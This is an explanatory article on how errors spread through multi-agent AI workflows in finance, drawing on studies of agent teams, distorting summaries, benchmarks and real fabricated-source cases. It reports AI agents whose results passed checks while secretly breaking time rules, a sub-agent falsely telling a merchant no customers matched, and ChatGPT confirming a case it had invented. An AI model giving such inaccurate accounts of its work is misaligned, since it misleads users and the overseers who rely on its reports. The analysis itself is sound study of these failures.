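Some studies find that teams of agents make fewer errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same computing budget. On tasks for entry-level financial analysts, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time on average, and teams with a central coordinator 63.1%. The team members researched regulation, filings and operations in parallel, and the coordinator combined their findings. But on planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every type of team did worse than a single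 agent.

The same paper reports that errors were "amplified" 17.2 times when agents worked without communicating, but this figure measures extra work in the logs, not wrong answers. By the paper's measure of failed tasks, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. On the finance tasks, coordinated teams failed 0.57 times as often.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) found that as three models revised an answer in turn, a hallucination score fell from 0.42 to 0.27 and factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%. However, the averages for each model match those for each position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B always went third. The hallucination score may have fallen simply because Llama hallucinated less by this measure.

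In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced a single false claim into a group of agents. By the end, 82% to 100% of the agents had repeated or relied on it, depending on how the group was organised.

Access to evidence probably explains part of the disagreement. The agents in the finance tasks could search the sources themselves, while most of the models in Singh and Pawar's workflow had only the previous model's text. A firm that adds a reviewing agent should therefore give that agent the filing.

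Measurement errors may also contribute. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), an automatic grader penalised agents for pointing out another agent's mistake. A reviewer that wrote "the draft gives $60 million, but the filing has no such figure" could lose marks in the same way.

### Summaries that change the recommendation

A workflow can go wrong even when every figure is correct, if a summary leaves out important details. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings-call transcripts, all from S&P 100 companies in fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4-mini summarised each document to about 4% or 5% of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated either the full text or the summary as bearish,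 neutral or bullish, roughly equivalent to sell, hold or buy.

Models sometimes change their recommendation when they read the same text twice, so the researchers measured that too.

| | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation changed with the summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Recommendation changed on rereading the full text | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Difference | 24.5 points | 19.2 points |

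These are averages for the two models. In *Flippin' heck*, the investment strategist Joachim Klement (2026) reports that rereading changed Gemini's recommendations more often than that, about 11% of the time for filings and 9% for earnings calls. Subtracting those rates from Gemini's rates after summarising, 33.0% and 23.9%, leaves about 22 and 15 percentage points. Either way, summarising changed far more recommendations than rereading did. The subtraction is approximate because a summary and random variation can both affect the same recommendation.

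Lee and colleagues also found that comparisons, qualifications and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When they put the missing context back, 37% of the recommendations that had changed for filings went back to the original. When they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts instead, only 16% to 19% did.

Asking the summarising model to keep this context reduced the share of changed recommendations from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings, but only from 24.9% to 22.1% for earnings calls. The researchers also had an agent compare summaries from two models with the source and choose the better-supported one. This reduced both rates to about 20%, still well above the rereading rates.

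The study measures consistency rather than accuracy, so when the full text and a summary lead to different recommendations, either could be correct. Both decision models were small and inexpensive, and larger models may be more consistent. Even so, a firm should not assume that a factually correct summary will lead to the same decision as the full document.

### Correct results from the wrong data

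Checking the final result can also miss errors in how a workflow reached it. *BuySideFlow* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 408 investment research tasks in Chinese, which they solved by writing programs to query a financial database. Many tasks required the agents to use only information an investor could have had on a past date. An agent could break this rule by using an annual report published three months later, or by leaving out companies that have since left the stock exchange. In a test of a trading strategy, such mistakes can make past performance look better than it was.

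Nine combinations of model and software produced the correct result on 16% to 37% of the tasks. The researchers audited 900 runs on 100 of the tasks. Of the 380 runs that passed the result check, 193 (50.8%) had broken the time rules, though two disputed conditions could move that count to between 188 and 198. In one passing run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched for funds in a category before selecting the version of each fund's classification that applied on the relevant date. The final list matched the reference, but searching in this order can pick up an outdated classification.

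To see whether these faults could affect results, the researchers made targeted changes to the data. They tested 135 of the 193 runs this way and exposed a fault in 113 of them (84%). The changes were designed to trigger the faults, so the 84% does not measure how often the faults would matter in practice.

A fabricated figure can pass a result check just as these runs did, although their agents did not have to invent anything to break the rules. If the true operating income were $59 million, a guess of $60 million might fall within the permitted tolerance, and the check would not show that the figure had no source. Automatic screening in *BuySideFlow* flagged only 49 of the 193 runs. A firm should therefore also inspect the data and steps behind a sample of results that passed.

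### Giving the coordinator a reason

The extraction model in the traced example needs a way to abstain that the next step can use. *EARS* describes such a system at the e-commerce company Shopify, where a coordinating model sends merchants' requests to smaller specialised models, or sub-agents. A sub-agent that can't complete a request returns a short explanation and one of four reasons: the request is ambiguous, information is missing, the sub-agent lacks the capability, or another sub-agent should handle it. The coordinator can then ask the user a question, try another sub-agent or explain what the system can't do.

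One merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The sub-agent had no access to gender or age data, so its original version searched customer tags for "male" and "30-50 years old". It found nothing, and the assistant told the merchant there were no such customers. The new version reported that it could not filter by gender or age, and the assistant suggested criteria it could use.

The share of requests that the sub-agents handled correctly rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four reasons in the prompt, without extra training, raised it only to 70.5%. Nearly all the improvement came from the sub-agent that selects customer groups, where about 24% of requests called for abstention. The sub-agent for business analytics did not improve, but fewer than 2% of its requests called for abstention. In a separate comparison on 2,000 real requests, human experts rated 84% of the new system's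 sessions successful, up from 71.5%. The sub-agents still failed to abstain in 30% of the cases where they should have.

The system has not had a comparable test in finance, but the method would suit the missing page. The extraction model would return "information missing: operating income", and the coordinator would try to fetch the complete filing. If that failed, it would stop the valuation and ask the analyst.

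### Real cases and financial losses

Invented sources have reached courts and governments. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT, which had invented it, and it replied that the case was real. The other relied on the first lawyer's work and signed the filing without checking the cases.

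In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a report that cost about A$440,000. The report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to nonexistent academic work. An academic noticed the problems after publication, and a revised version disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI. Both cases involved people passing on invented sources rather than an invented figure moving through an automated valuation.

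There is little evidence of financial losses from such figures. The studies above count surviving errors, changed recommendations and failed tasks, but none traces a fabricated figure to money an investor lost. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to September 2026, lists chains of hallucinations as an unsolved problem. It covers 80 trading systems that researchers had tested with backtests, simulations, benchmarks or live trading. Only 47 of the 80 studies explicitly accounted for transaction costs, so even the reported profits are often uncertain.

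The closest evidence concerns lost context rather than fabricated figures. Lee and colleagues tested a commercial forecasting product and measured how well its predictions ranked companies by their actual returns in the next quarter. Based on the percentages they report, this measure was about 13% lower with ordinary summaries than with the full documents. This suggests that summaries can make forecasts worse, but they do not give the underlying scores or convert the difference into money.

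Losses from fabricated figures may be hard to find, because an investment can lose money for many reasons and firms have little incentive to publish their mistakes. A firm can still estimate its own exposure by running past filings through a test copy of the workflow, with and without a planted false figure. Running the unaltered filings twice would show how many recommendations change anyway. Multiplying the additional changes by the size of the positions would then show how much money depends on an unchecked figure.
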